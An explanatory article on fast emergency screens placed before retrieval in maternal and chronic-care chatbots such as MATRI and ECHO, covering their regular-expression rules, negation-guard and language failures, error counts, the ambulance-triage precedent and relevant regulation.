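# Fast emergency screens placed before retrieval in clinical chatbots: why they are used and how they fail

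## What the gate does and where it sits

A clinical chatbot is a program that answers questions about health in a chat window or messaging app. Some serve hospital staff, and others answer patients directly, often with no clinician reading along. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years earlier. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice that chatbots give patients, cites a KFF finding that, for 41% of users, a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot that answers patients therefore ends up doing some triage (deciding how soon a person needs care, and what kind), whether or not its makers intended it to.

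Many clinical chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A large language model alone answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong for the patient's country. With RAG, the program first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question (the retrieval step). It then gives the model those passages along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The operator chooses the documents, so a service in India can answer from Indian guidelines.

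Some clinical chatbots use a gate, which checks each message for signs of an emergency before retrieval begins. Developers build the gate from written rules, a small trained classifier, or both. It can send a template reply that clinicians wrote in advance, or let the message continue to retrieval and then to a later language model that writes an answer. The system can miss an emergency by treating an urgent message as less urgent (under-triage), which can delay care. It can also raise a false alarm by escalating a message unnecessarily (over-triage), which can send people to a clinic when they don't need to go.

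### What counts as an emergency

A gate for pregnant women has to recognise cardiac and psychiatric emergencies as well as obstetric ones. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a single list, *Urgent Maternal Warning Signs and Symptoms*, for pregnancy and the year after delivery. It includes a baby that has stopped moving in the womb and bleeding that soaks a pad within an hour, as well as chest pain, a racing or irregular heartbeat, and thoughts of harming oneself or the baby. The CDC advises seeking medical care immediately for any of these signs.

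WHO's *Counselling for Maternal and Newborn Health Care* (2013), a handbook for health workers, sorts warning signs by urgency. A woman with vaginal bleeding, convulsions, severe abdominal pain or difficulty breathing should go to a hospital or health centre at once. A woman with milder abdominal pain, or with swelling of the fingers, face and legs, should go as soon as possible. CDC advises immediate care for fever at 38°C, but WHO puts fever in the less urgent group unless the woman is also too weak to get out of bed.

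The same symptom can also be an emergency in one patient and routine in another. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe a system that flags urgent messages for the nurses of Noora Health, a non-profit that answers more than 50,000 medical queries a month over WhatsApp. They write that fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. Their rules treat burning urination in pregnancy as an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. Reduced fetal movement counts as an emergency from the second trimester on, but not in the first, when a mother cannot normally feel movement. Patients often leave out details such as the child's age, the stage of pregnancy or whether they have a fever.

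Clinicians disagree even when they have the patient's details. Two of Noora's clinicians independently labelled 769 messages with the patient's record available, and they agreed on 83% of them. Any figure for a gate's accuracy therefore measures how well it matches one group of clinicians' reading of one protocol.

### The path of a message

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot with such a gate in enough detail to trace individual messages through it. The chatbot, also called MATRI, answers questions about pregnancy, recovery after birth and newborn care for WhatsApp users in several Indian states, in English, Hindi and Assamese. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it with Nivi, the company that runs the WhatsApp service, and with a public-health non-profit and a hospital in India. Users write short messages that often mix languages and omit the week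 of pregnancy.

The service went live in January 2026, and a randomised pilot began the next month. About a fifth of the 14,961 users assigned to MATRI wrote something substantive in their first two weeks, and a third of those messages mentioned a specific symptom or condition. According to its designers, MATRI answers routine questions and tells people when to seek care, but does not diagnose or prescribe.

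One of the example messages in the paper is "Mild back pain at 24 weeks". MATRI handles it in four steps:

1. It detects the life stage: pregnancy, the period after birth, or newborn. Fixed text patterns look for cues such as a due date or a caesarean. If the platform already has the week of pregnancy on record, the record takes precedence, and a message with no cue counts as pregnancy.
2. It triages the message in the light of that stage. The gate looks for written danger-sign patterns. If it finds none, it compares the message with 22 stored descriptions of emergencies, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for a text's meaning so that a program can measure how alike two texts are. Mild back pain with no danger signs passes.
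3. It retrieves. MATRI searches a collection of maternal and newborn guidelines by keyword and by embedding, merges the results, re-orders them with a model trained on biomedical searches, and keeps the seven best passages.
4. It generates. The later model writes an answer from those passages, in the user's language. Its instructions forbid naming drug brands and require it to admit when the passages do not contain the answer.

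"Bleeding heavily since morning" takes a much shorter path. The stage is again pregnancy, but this time a pattern for haemorrhage matches and the gate marks the message as an emergency. A keyword check then picks one of three templates, written for mental-health crises, domestic violence and medical emergencies. The woman receives the medical one, which tells her to seek emergency care immediately and says that the chatbot cannot give emergency advice. MATRI searches no documents for her, and no language model composes any part of the reply. (Had she written in Hindi, a language model would have translated her message before triage, because the embedding comparison works on English text.)

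Triage in MATRI has three outcomes: emergency now, same day, and pass. A new mother who writes "Breast is red and painful, have fever" gets the same-day outcome because she may have an infection that a clinician should see today. In Jha and colleagues' published procedure, her message still continues to retrieval, and the program puts the same-day template above the generated answer. Only "emergency now" ends the process at the gate. Which symptoms belong in each category is a clinical judgement, and sources differ. MATRI puts "Baby moving less than usual" under same day, although CDC tells a woman with that symptom to seek care immediately and Noora's rules make it an emergency for most of pregnancy.

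A pass is also provisional, because the later model has to begin its draft with its own label, which is one of the three kinds of emergency, same day, or pass. It is instructed to choose the medical-emergency label if danger signs appear in the message or in the retrieved passages. The program reads this label before the user sees anything. If the label is an emergency, the program discards the draft and sends a template. If it is same day, the program puts the template above the answer. Otherwise, it removes the label and sends the answer as written. In tests, this later check produced 160 of the 263 escalations, and the gate produced the other 103.

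### Counting the errors

For those tests, MATRI's partners wrote 150 patient profiles and assigned each the outcome that experts considered right. The team then tested the system on messages based on the profiles in each of the three languages, 450 in all. The table shows the combined results of the gate and the later model, counting both "emergency now" and "same day" as emergencies.

| | Escalated | Let through | Total |
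|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 239 | 31 | 270 |
| Not an emergency | 24 | 156 | 180 |
| Total | 263 | 187 | 450 |

Four measures come out of these counts:

- Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the system catches: 239 of 270, or 88.5%. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the system correctly lets through: 156 of 180, or 86.7%.
- Precision is the share of escalated messages that are true emergencies: 239 of 263, or 90.9%. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.
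- Prevalence is the share of all messages that are true emergencies: 270 of 450, or 60%.

The prevalence of emergencies is high because the partners chose the profiles to test triage, and this raises the measured precision. If only 5% of messages were emergencies, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the system would catch 44 of the 50 emergencies in 1,000 messages and raise about 127 false alarms. Only about one escalation in four would be a real emergency.

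Emergencies seem to make up well below 60% of messages in live services. Noora's system flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages as emergencies, and nurses rejected 17.8% of those flags, so accepted emergencies made up about 15% of messages. The true share is probably somewhat higher because this figure excludes emergencies the system missed.

The table also counts a message as caught when the system escalated it to the wrong level. Fourteen of the 239 were immediate emergencies that MATRI marked as same day. By the definition of under-triage above, those fourteen are missed emergencies too.

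### Other filters in the same chatbot

Chatbots usually have several safety checks, and the gate is easy to confuse with the others. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a software library of such checks, sorts them mainly by where they act. Input rails check the user's message before the program calls the language model, retrieval rails filter the retrieved passages, and output rails check the finished response before the user sees it. In these terms, the gate is an input rail, and MATRI's label check is on the output side. An output check can catch a dangerous sentence in the answer, which the gate cannot do because it runs before the answer is written. But an output check can act only after the chatbot has finished searching and writing.

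jxnl.co's *Two-Stage Triage System*, a practitioner's design guide, puts a check at three points: a gate on the raw message, a test of whether the retrieved passages are good enough to answer from, and a filter on the draft. A message that fails any of them goes to a human. Readers who consult the guide should know that its error labels run the other way from the usual medical ones. When the chatbot answers a message that it should have escalated, the guide calls this a "false positive", because it treats the decision to answer as the positive result.

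An emergency gate is only one kind of input check. ECHO, a Turkish assistant for people with chronic illness (Külçe, Esen and colleagues, 2026), checks every message against three sets of text patterns in under a millisecond. One set looks for attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, one for explicit signs of crisis, and one for requests unrelated to health, such as writing code. A match in any set blocks the message before the language model runs, but only the crisis patterns act as an emergency gate, because they bring up the patient's emergency contacts. The other two produce a brief refusal. Missing an off-topic request is also much less serious than missing a crisis, since the user only gets help with something unrelated to health. The gate does not have to be the program's first step, and ECHO looks up stored information about the patient before it screens the message.

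A chatbot can have an emergency reply without having a gate. *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a service that helps families in South Carolina find maternal and child health resources. The service screens messages for scope and limits its answers to a curated collection. For emergencies, it relies on a predefined message and on instructions to the same language model that writes its ordinary replies. An emergency request brought up that message in the paper's functional check. A user might see no difference from MATRI, but in this design the warning depends on the model recognising the emergency and following its instructions.

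## Why a fast screen runs first

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, gave three reasons for keeping language models out of MATRI's gate: it responds quickly, people can interpret its decisions, and its failures are predictable. Other developers add that a template contains no invented text, and that a small check is cheap and can run without sending patients' messages to an outside company. The gate can run first because it is fast, but speed is probably the reason that matters least to the patient.

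### Speed

Külçe and colleagues timed ECHO, the Turkish assistant, from its written-rule checks to its finished answers. A full turn, which may include looking up or updating the patient's records, takes several seconds with small OpenAI models.

Sato, Matsushita and colleagues (2025), in *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication*, timed the small encoder in LENOHA, a system that answers questions from patients awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy. The encoder turns each message into an embedding but generates no text. LENOHA compares the embedding with those of a few thousand stored questions and, if one is close enough, returns its clinician-approved answer word for word. LENOHA separates clinical questions from small talk and does not look for emergencies, but an emergency screen built on the same encoder should take about as long.

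| Step | System | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Written-rule checks | ECHO | under 0.001 |
| Encoder finds a stored answer | LENOHA | 0.10 |
| First words of a generated answer appear | ECHO | under 3 |
| Full turn with GPT-5.4 Nano | ECHO | 4.82 |
| One sentence of small talk from a local model with 8 billion parameters | LENOHA | 8.51 |
| Full turn with GPT-5 Mini | ECHO | 8.78 |

These times come from different machines and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. LENOHA's lookup is a simple kind of retrieval that takes a tenth of a second. MATRI's retrieval involves more processing, but generating the answer probably still takes most of the total time.

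The check's speed can also make the whole system seem faster than it is. In ECHO, an emergency reply has to wait for the lookup of stored patient information. In MATRI, a woman writing in Hindi or Assamese has to wait for the translation, even when a written rule would have caught her message immediately.

A few seconds matter most in cardiac arrest. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which each minute cut from an ambulance's response time raised survival by 24%. At that rate, saving all 8.78 seconds of ECHO's slower turn would raise survival from the 7.9% then usual in England to about 8.2%. This estimate assumes that the chatbot's reply sends the ambulance, but somebody has to read the message, believe it and make the call. A bystander who types to a chatbot beside a person in cardiac arrest has already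 lost more time than the screen can save.

The case for speed is weaker still for other emergencies. Turner and colleagues also cite a British study of 12,319 patients with apparently life-threatening emergencies, which found no difference in death rates when the ambulance took longer than eight minutes. A woman with a haemorrhage should leave for hospital at once, but eight seconds adds very little to her journey. The practical benefit of speed is that an operator can check every message without making anyone wait.

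### The precedent in telephone care

English ambulance services put a short screen before a slower assessment in 2015 for a similar reason. Call-takers on the 999 emergency line had 60 seconds to assess most calls before the official response clock started, so services often sent vehicles, sometimes several to one patient, before anyone knew what was wrong. The Ambulance Response Programme gave call-takers more time, eventually up to 240 seconds. The short screen ran first because a longer assessment could delay help for someone who had stopped breathing.

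The programme therefore added three opening questions about whether the patient is breathing, is awake, and is breathing noisily. If the patient is not breathing, or is unconscious with noisy breathing, the service sends an ambulance immediately. Otherwise, the call-taker asks what happened and picks the main problem from a fixed list. Choking and drowning also trigger immediate dispatch. Every other caller goes through the full assessment.

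In the four services that Turner and colleagues compared, this opening step identified 59% of the calls later placed in the most urgent category. The share was about 45% in three services and 75% in the fourth, and the evaluators could not explain the gap. In a related set of 845,350 calls, the step identified 68% of cardiac arrests (3,353 of 4,913). The screen therefore missed many of the worst emergencies, which the service relied on the full assessment to find. The evaluators found no serious incidents caused by the longer assessment. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme Review* (2018) recommended making such opening questions compulsory for all 999 calls.

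The most striking result came from London, where call-takers recognised possible cardiac arrests in 35 seconds on average after the ambulance service introduced the questions in 2017, down from 65. But this was a before-and-after comparison in one service. A controlled analysis of the wider pilot found no reduction in the time taken to assign an ambulance to the most urgent calls. That analysis measured the combined effect of the questions and the extra assessment time.

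The opening questions can also get in the way of what the caller is trying to say. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examined 38 calls about patients who were alive when the call began and later went into cardiac arrest. In half of them, the caller tried to explain the problem while the call-taker was still working through the opening questions. One caller answered the breathing question with "yes, well" and began to describe a woman who had been ill all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The call-taker treated the "yes" as the answer and moved on, and the script might never return to breathing. The study deliberately included difficult calls and had no calls without the questions for comparison, so it could not measure whether the questions slowed calls overall.

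A chatbot's gate avoids that clash because it reads what the patient has already written and asks no questions. But the telephone screen is useful because a call-taker can ask whether someone is breathing when the caller hasn't mentioned it, and the gate can't. The ambulance evidence supports running a fast screen first, provided that a proper assessment follows, but it can't be used to estimate how many emergencies a text gate will catch.

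### Predictable decisions and fixed words

Written rules give the same decision on the same message every time. A pattern written to match soaked pads will always miss a message about soaked sheets, but a reviewer who finds the gap can add the missing words, rerun the old test messages and see exactly what changed. A language model may catch the soaked sheets even if no one anticipated that wording, but its developers can't list in advance the wordings it will misclassify. Predictability makes mistakes easier to find and repair, but it doesn't protect patients whose messages are missed before the repair.

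Fixed replies also let clinicians approve every word in advance. Sato and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks whether water is allowed the night before a gastroscopy. If a model wrongly generates a "yes", the patient may lose the appointment or come to harm. LENOHA avoids this risk by never generating text in reply to a clinical question. An emergency gate likewise uses fixed replies for the messages where false reassurance would do the most harm.

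Jha and colleagues asked three maternal-health experts to rate 59 model-generated answers. The experts found serious errors of correctness in two and no serious safety problem in any, though with a sample this small the true rate of safety problems could be as high as 6%. All 59 answered informational questions, so the ratings don't show how the model would handle a haemorrhage.

A second comparison in the same paper is only weak evidence for the gate. The team ran 781 real questions through the chatbot with and without triage, and Google's Gemini Pro scored the answers from 1 (best) to 3. With triage, the average score improved from 1.57 to 1.39 for correctness and from 1.22 to 1.12 for flagging emergencies. But in the final system, only 17 of the 781 questions received template replies, and 13 of those were refusals of questions judged out of scope. Seventeen replies could shift either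 average by at most 0.04. Either something else that changed along with triage produced most of the improvement, or the comparison used an earlier version whose gate fired more often.

Fixed wording doesn't protect a patient if the chatbot sends the wrong template. The experts agreed with all four emergency templates among the 17 but disagreed with two of the refusals, one of which went to a person describing a vague pain that might have been a crisis.

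A better argument for putting the check before retrieval as well as before the model is that the search can miss the passage about a danger sign. The model may then answer from passages that are on the right subject but omit the warning. A check that reads only the patient's message is unaffected by a poor search. In a test with 100 synthetic questions, the search method that MATRI uses put a directly helpful passage among its top five results for 74 questions and among its top ten for 88. MATRI passes seven passages to the model, so the model would have had no such passage for between 12 and 26 of those questions.

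### Rules that clinicians can change

A readable list can let clinicians understand a fault and the effects of fixing it without knowing anything about software. Turner and colleagues report that South Central Ambulance Service's opening questions and list were identifying only 46% of the most urgent calls. Staff looked up how call-takers had recorded the rest and found most of them under four headings: breathing problems, fits, stroke, and unconsciousness without noisy breathing. The service began sending an ambulance immediately for those four as well, which raised the share identified to about 77% but also sent urgent ambulances to some patients who turned out not to need them.

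Parts of a typical gate are harder to read than its written rules. MATRI's embedding comparison escalates a message when its similarity score passes a threshold. A doctor can edit the stored descriptions of emergencies but can't tell by reading them which new messages will score highly. Clinicians therefore have less control over this part of the gate than over the written rules.

### Cost and privacy

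Sato and colleagues give two figures for the energy LENOHA's encoder uses per message, 1.0 and 2.2 milliwatt-hours. The local language model used about 168 milliwatt-hours for each one-sentence reply. A gate of this kind clearly uses little energy, but it saves the energy of generating an answer only when it stops a message. MATRI's templates replaced about 2% of answers in the test on real questions, so they would have saved only about 2% of the energy used for answers. Saving energy is therefore a poor reason to add a gate, though it is a reason to build the gate from something small.

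Privacy also depends on the rest of the system. ECHO and LENOHA can run entirely on local hardware, so no patient data has to leave it. In tests, MATRI used GPT-4 Turbo, which runs on OpenAI's servers, to write the answers. When a chatbot relies on an outside server like this, a local gate keeps private only the messages it stops. These may include the most sensitive ones, about suicide or domestic violence, but the great majority of messages are still sent to the server.

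### What the law requires

California, the European Union and the United States federal government all have rules that bear on emergency messages, but none of these rules specifically requires a check before the language model runs.

The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) forbids operators to run a companion chatbot without a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law has applied since January 1, 2026. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they made (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). People can sue for damages of at least $1,000 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*).

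The law's scope is narrow. Built In, a technology news site, says it covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, but excludes customer-service chatbots. It probably doesn't cover a service that only answers questions about pregnancy, though it might cover an assistant that keeps a long relationship with a patient. The referral duty concerns suicide and self-harm, so it would not cover a haemorrhage. An operator could comply by having the main model make the referral, but a gate that records each template it sends would make the annual count easy.

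The European Union's AI Act (2024) lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among high-risk uses, along with systems that classify emergency calls. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks and register their products, among other duties. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2028.

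Whether a chatbot's gate counts as such a triage system is less clear. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines, under which classification depends partly on a system's intended purpose and an emergency triage system may also be a medical device. A developer who advertises a gate as triage may therefore take on more duties than one who says only that the chatbot tells people when to seek care.

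In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued revised guidance on which clinical decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the guidance covers only tools for health professionals and that the FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions. Decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training. An emergency screen for patients therefore has no obvious exemption. Developers have legal reasons to provide a reliable emergency response and keep records of it, but they can decide where to place it in the system.

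### Could the model do the triage itself?

A capable language model could judge the urgency of every message, and there is evidence that it would do so well. In MATRI's tests, the later model's check produced more of the escalations than the gate did. Sato and colleagues gave 400 test messages to Google's Gemini in spring 2025, and it separated clinical questions from small talk without an error. Their best encoder made seven errors, including treating a question about numbness in the tongue or lips as small talk. The test messages were tidy sentences drafted by other language models, and none of this measured emergencies directly. However, models have improved a good deal since then.

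*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) came closer to the clinical task. It tested automated systems on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had graded on a four-level scale of severity. It scored the systems by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. OpenAI's ready-made moderation filter averaged 0.395 across the four levels, while a language model given the psychiatrist's definitions averaged 0.562. But the filter scored 0.860 when it only had to separate the two more severe levels from the two less severe ones, which is closer to the decision an emergency screen has to make. The language model's advantage was in the finer grading, and it was often wrong even there.

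ECHO's small classifier had higher overall accuracy than four language models, although those models had no task-specific training and are well behind today's best. TRACE is meant to combine the two approaches by using a language model to extract the symptoms and fixed rules to assess them, but it still requires a model call.

A developer can reduce the delay of screening with a model by running the screen in parallel with the ordinary answer. When a message arrives, the program starts retrieval and the answer while a second model checks only whether the message is urgent. The program holds the answer back until it has the result of that check. If the check takes three seconds and the answer takes eight, an ordinary user waits eight seconds instead of the eleven it would take to run them in sequence, and a user with an emergency gets the template after three. Those three seconds rarely matter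 clinically, so this is a serious alternative to a rule-based gate.

Running the screen in parallel with the answer means the operator pays for an extra model call on every message and discards the unfinished answer whenever the screen flags an emergency. If the chatbot normally shows its answer as the model writes it, it must either delay the first words or risk showing a patient half of a reassuring reply before the warning replaces it. The message also reaches any outside model before the program has checked how sensitive it is. Running a rule check in parallel would save less than a millisecond, so the arrangement makes sense only for slower checks.

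The best answer to objections against the gate is to keep it and add the model's judgement, in parallel or afterwards. Jha and colleagues wanted MATRI's gate to deal with clear cases quickly. They did not expect it to be accurate on every message, and they left the model free to escalate messages the gate passed. As long as the model can do this, the gate's main drawback is extra false alarms. It is harder to tell how many extra emergencies the gate catches, because the evaluation scored it together with the model's later check. Measuring this would require giving the model alone the messages that the gate had stopped and counting the emergencies it missed.

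## Gates built from written rules

The simplest gate is a list of phrases. A program escalates any message that contains one of them. Nobody could list every wording, because "soaking a pad", "soaked two pads" and "soaking through pads" all describe the same bleeding. Developers therefore write patterns that each cover many phrases, usually in a notation called regular expressions.

Most characters in a regular expression match themselves. A few symbols have special meanings, and these five are enough to read the rules that Jha and colleagues print for MATRI:

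- `\s+` matches one or more spaces, so `chest\s+pain` matches "chest pain" even if the user typed two spaces.
- `?` makes whatever comes just before it optional, so `pads?` matches both "pad" and "pads".
- `|` separates alternatives inside brackets, so `soak(ing|ed)?` matches "soak", "soaking" and "soaked".
- `.*` matches any run of characters, so `soak(ing|ed)?.*pads?` matches "soaked" followed later by "pads", whatever comes between them.
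- `\b` marks the edge of a word. Without it, a match can begin in the middle of a longer word.

A pattern matches letters in a certain order, regardless of what they mean. "My pads are soaked" doesn't match the pattern above, because that pattern requires "soaked" to come before "pads".

### The rules in MATRI

MATRI first looks for the life stage. "Trimester" and "due date" indicate pregnancy, for example, while "since delivery" and "c-section" indicate the period after birth. The gate then applies the emergency rules, then the same-day rules.

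| Outcome | Category | Wording that the printed patterns match |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency now | Suicide or self-harm | "suicidal", "want to die", "ending my life" |
| Emergency now | Domestic violence | "he hit me", "afraid for my safety", "not safe at home" |
| Emergency now | Haemorrhage | "heavy bleeding", "soaked two pads", "hemorrhage" |
| Emergency now | Seizure | "seizure", "convulsion", "shaking uncontrollably" |
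| Emergency now | Chest pain or breathlessness | "chest pain", "can't breathe", "gasping for air" |
| Emergency now | Signs of dangerously high blood pressure | "severe headache" followed by "vision", "seeing spots", "epigastric pain" |
| Same day | Breast infection | "mastitis", "breast pain" followed by "fever" |
| Same day | Reduced fetal movement | "baby" followed by "not moving", "fewer kicks" |
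| Same day | Urinary infection with fever | "UTI" or "urine" followed by "fever" |
| Same day | Infected wound | "wound", "incision" or "c-section" followed by "pus", "infected" or "smell" |

A woman who writes "I do not have chest pain" shouldn't get the emergency template, so the gate cancels a match if "not", "no", "never", "without" or "denies" appears in the 50 characters before it. If no rule matches, the gate runs a similarity check, which compares the message with stored descriptions of emergencies.

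Jha and colleagues call the printed patterns representative and have not released the code, so the deployed program may differ. Their examples suggest that it does. They say a mastitis pattern caught "Breast is red and painful, have fever", but the printed pattern requires "pain", "red" or "warm" directly after "breast", and in this message "is" comes between them. The failures below follow from the printed rules, so they show how rules of this kind go wrong but not how often MATRI fails.

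### A "not" that belongs to something else

Suppose a pregnant woman writes: "The baby is not moving and I have chest pain." The printed rules handle her message as follows.

1. The pattern `chest\s+pain` matches, which should make the message an emergency.
2. The guard checks the text in front of the match. Only 34 characters come before "chest", so the 50-character window reaches the start of the message and takes in the word "not". That "not" is about the baby's movement, but the guard cancels the chest-pain match anyway.
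3. No other emergency rule matches, so the gate tries the same-day rules. The pattern `baby.*not\s+mov` matches. This time the "not" is inside the match, and the only word in front of it is "The", so the guard lets the match stand.
4. The gate marks the message as same day and stops. The similarity check might have picked up the chest pain, but it runs only when no rule has matched.

If she had put the two clauses in the other order, "I have chest pain and the baby is not moving", the gate would have sent the emergency template, because no negative word would have come before "chest pain".

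MATRI can still recognize an emergency that its gate has marked as same-day, because those messages go on to a later model whose instructions list both chest pain and absent fetal movement as emergencies. In a chatbot where the gate makes the final decision, a woman whose emergency was missed this way would be told only to see someone that day.

Shortening the window doesn't solve the problem. The guard should cancel "I do not have any fever, vomiting or chest pain", but it needs a window of at least 32 characters to reach the "not". In the first message, 22 characters are enough to reach the wrong "not", so any window long enough for the second message will also cancel the real emergency in the first. A better guard would stop searching back at "and", "but" or the start of a sentence, which would handle both messages correctly.

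It still wouldn't handle "I have never had such heavy bleeding", where "never" emphasizes how heavy the bleeding is but the guard cancels the match. The list of negative words also omits "don't", so "I don't have chest pain" raises a false alarm. It does include "denies", which doctors use in their notes ("patient denies chest pain") but few patients would type.

The safest repair is probably to change what happens after a cancellation. The gate could run its similarity check on the message even when a same-day rule has matched, and use the result only to raise the urgency. This would cause some extra false alarms.

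MATRI's test results don't show how much harm the guard does. The full system marked fourteen immediate emergencies as same day. These were spread over all three languages, and Jha and colleagues don't say how many, if any, came from cancelled matches.

### Words that the patterns lack

MATRI escalates "Bleeding heavily since morning", although the message doesn't match the printed pattern `heavy\s+bleed(ing)?`. Jha and colleagues attribute the escalation to a haemorrhage cue, so the program presumably has a pattern that they didn't print. The printed pattern also doesn't match "heavy vaginal bleeding", because it allows only whitespace between "heavy" and "bleed". The pattern `hemorrhag` doesn't match the British spelling "haemorrhage", which is standard in India.

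Word order also causes misses. The blood-pressure rule matches "severe headache and blurred vision" but not "blurred vision and severe headache". Similarly, `chest\s+pain` doesn't match "pain in my chest". It also misses typing errors such as "chest pian", which people in pain or in a panic probably make more often. A curly apostrophe in "can't breathe" can also prevent a match, because many phones insert one and a program treats it as a different character from a straight one. MATRI cleans up each message before triage, which may fix the apostrophe problem.

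Written rules are harder to fix for euphemisms than for misspellings. People often hint at suicide or violence at home, and a pattern has to match the hint word for word. Jha and colleagues report that MATRI treats "I can't go on anymore" as a suicide emergency, but none of the printed patterns matches it. A developer could add "can't go on", but that would also flag a tired mother who might write that she can't go on breastfeeding. MATRI has a similarity check for indirect messages like "I can't go on anymore".

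### The wrong patient, or only part of the story

A mother writes about her ten-day-old son: "Fever since last night and not feeding." MATRI's policy treats fever with poor feeding in a newborn as an immediate emergency. But the message doesn't mention a baby, so MATRI uses its default life stage, pregnancy, and none of the printed rules covers fever alone in pregnancy. The similarity check may also miss the emergency, because its descriptions depend on the life stage too.

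The platform's records can also mislead the gate. MATRI gives the recorded week of pregnancy priority over cues in the message, so if nobody updates the record after the birth, the gate could keep treating a new mother as pregnant. Jagga and colleagues list outdated patient profiles as a known cause of wrong decisions in Noora Health's system. Cues in the message can be wrong too. "My c-section is next Friday" contains a cue for the period after birth, although the sender is still pregnant. When the stage is uncertain, a developer could apply the rules for every stage and keep the most urgent result, though this would again cause more false alarms.

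Danger signs can also arrive in separate messages. On WhatsApp, a woman might send "severe headache since yesterday" and then, a minute later, "now my vision is blurry". These match the blood-pressure rule only when read together. MATRI's published procedure takes one message and the stored record as its input, and Noora's system also judges one message at a time. Jha and colleagues don't count emergencies split across messages, though their weekly reviewers do look for conversational fragments and for failures to use earlier messages.

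Joining the last few messages before matching would fix the headache example but could create a new failure. If the chatbot asks about fever and the woman answers "No" and then "Heavy bleeding", the joined text reads "No heavy bleeding" and the guard cancels the match. The guard should therefore look only within a single message, even when the patterns search across several. A bare "yes" to "Is the bleeding heavy?" is harder to catch because the danger sign appears only in the chatbot's question. The gate would have to read the question along with the answer.

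### Messages in other languages

The printed patterns are all in English. MATRI translates Hindi and Assamese messages, but in its published procedure it applies the rules to the original text and uses the translation only in later steps. An English pattern can match a Hindi message that borrows the right English words, such as "heavy bleeding ho rahi hai", but not "chest mein dard", one of the phrases for chest pain in Noora's vocabulary. The gate still escalated 31 messages in the Hindi test and 36 in the Assamese one, against 36 in English. Either the similarity check triggered most of the escalations of translated messages, or the program has Hindi and Assamese patterns that the paper doesn't print.

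Writing patterns for each language is difficult because many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of Hindi messages and 73% of Telugu messages to an Indian maternal-health service were romanised. One Hindi message spells the word for "what" as both "kya" and "ky", and shortens "nahi" ("not") to "ni". Patterns and negation guards would have to allow for all of these spellings.

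An alternative is to translate every message into English before matching. A translator can turn "chest mein dard" into "chest pain" and will often correct spelling too. But the gate then has to wait for a language model, and its decisions are only as predictable as the translation. If the model translates a message as "heavy bleeding" one day and "bleeding heavily" the next, the printed rule catches only the first wording.

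Language models have trouble with romanised text too. Khullar and colleagues gave eight models 3,153 real messages in English, five Indian languages and Nepali, and asked them to label each as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. They scored the models by F1 on a scale of 100, averaged over the three labels and weighted by how common each was. The strongest models scored between 1 and 8 points lower on average for romanised messages than for messages in the native script, and the gap reached 24 points in Nepali. Because the study tested language models, it applies to a rule-based gate mainly through the translation step.

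The headline figure also overstates the danger. The table shows how four of the strongest models handled the messages.

| What the models did | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled an emergency correctly | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Labelled an emergency as not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Labelled an emergency as too vague to tell | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Labelled a non-emergency as an emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
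| Labelled a non-emergency as too vague to tell | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models caught almost the same share of emergencies in both scripts. Most of the lost accuracy came from labelling romanised messages as too vague, and a chatbot can respond to that label by asking a question. The first row is more worrying because it shows that the models mislabelled about a third of emergencies in either script.

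People who type in Latin letters may also write about different things. To rule that out, the team translated 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health, into both scripts. The romanised versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average.

Translation recovered most of the score lost on romanised messages. When GPT-4o first translated them into English, its score rose from 75.9 to 78.9, slightly above its 78.5 on native script. Qwen3-80B improved from 70.5 to 77.1. But when the team told GPT-4o to rewrite every message in clean native script and reason step by step before deciding, the share of romanised emergencies it caught fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Doing this only for messages the model had first labelled too vague raised the share to 69.3%. The test introduced rewriting and reasoning together, so it isn't clear which caused the drop.

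How much a translator can help a rule-based gate probably depends on the language. The team examined the written reasoning behind the mistakes that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, made on real romanised messages. In 73% of the Hindi mistakes, the model had understood the message but misjudged its urgency, a judgement that fixed rules could take over. It had misunderstood the message itself in 81% of the Kannada mistakes, and rules applied to such a poor translation would repeat the misunderstanding.

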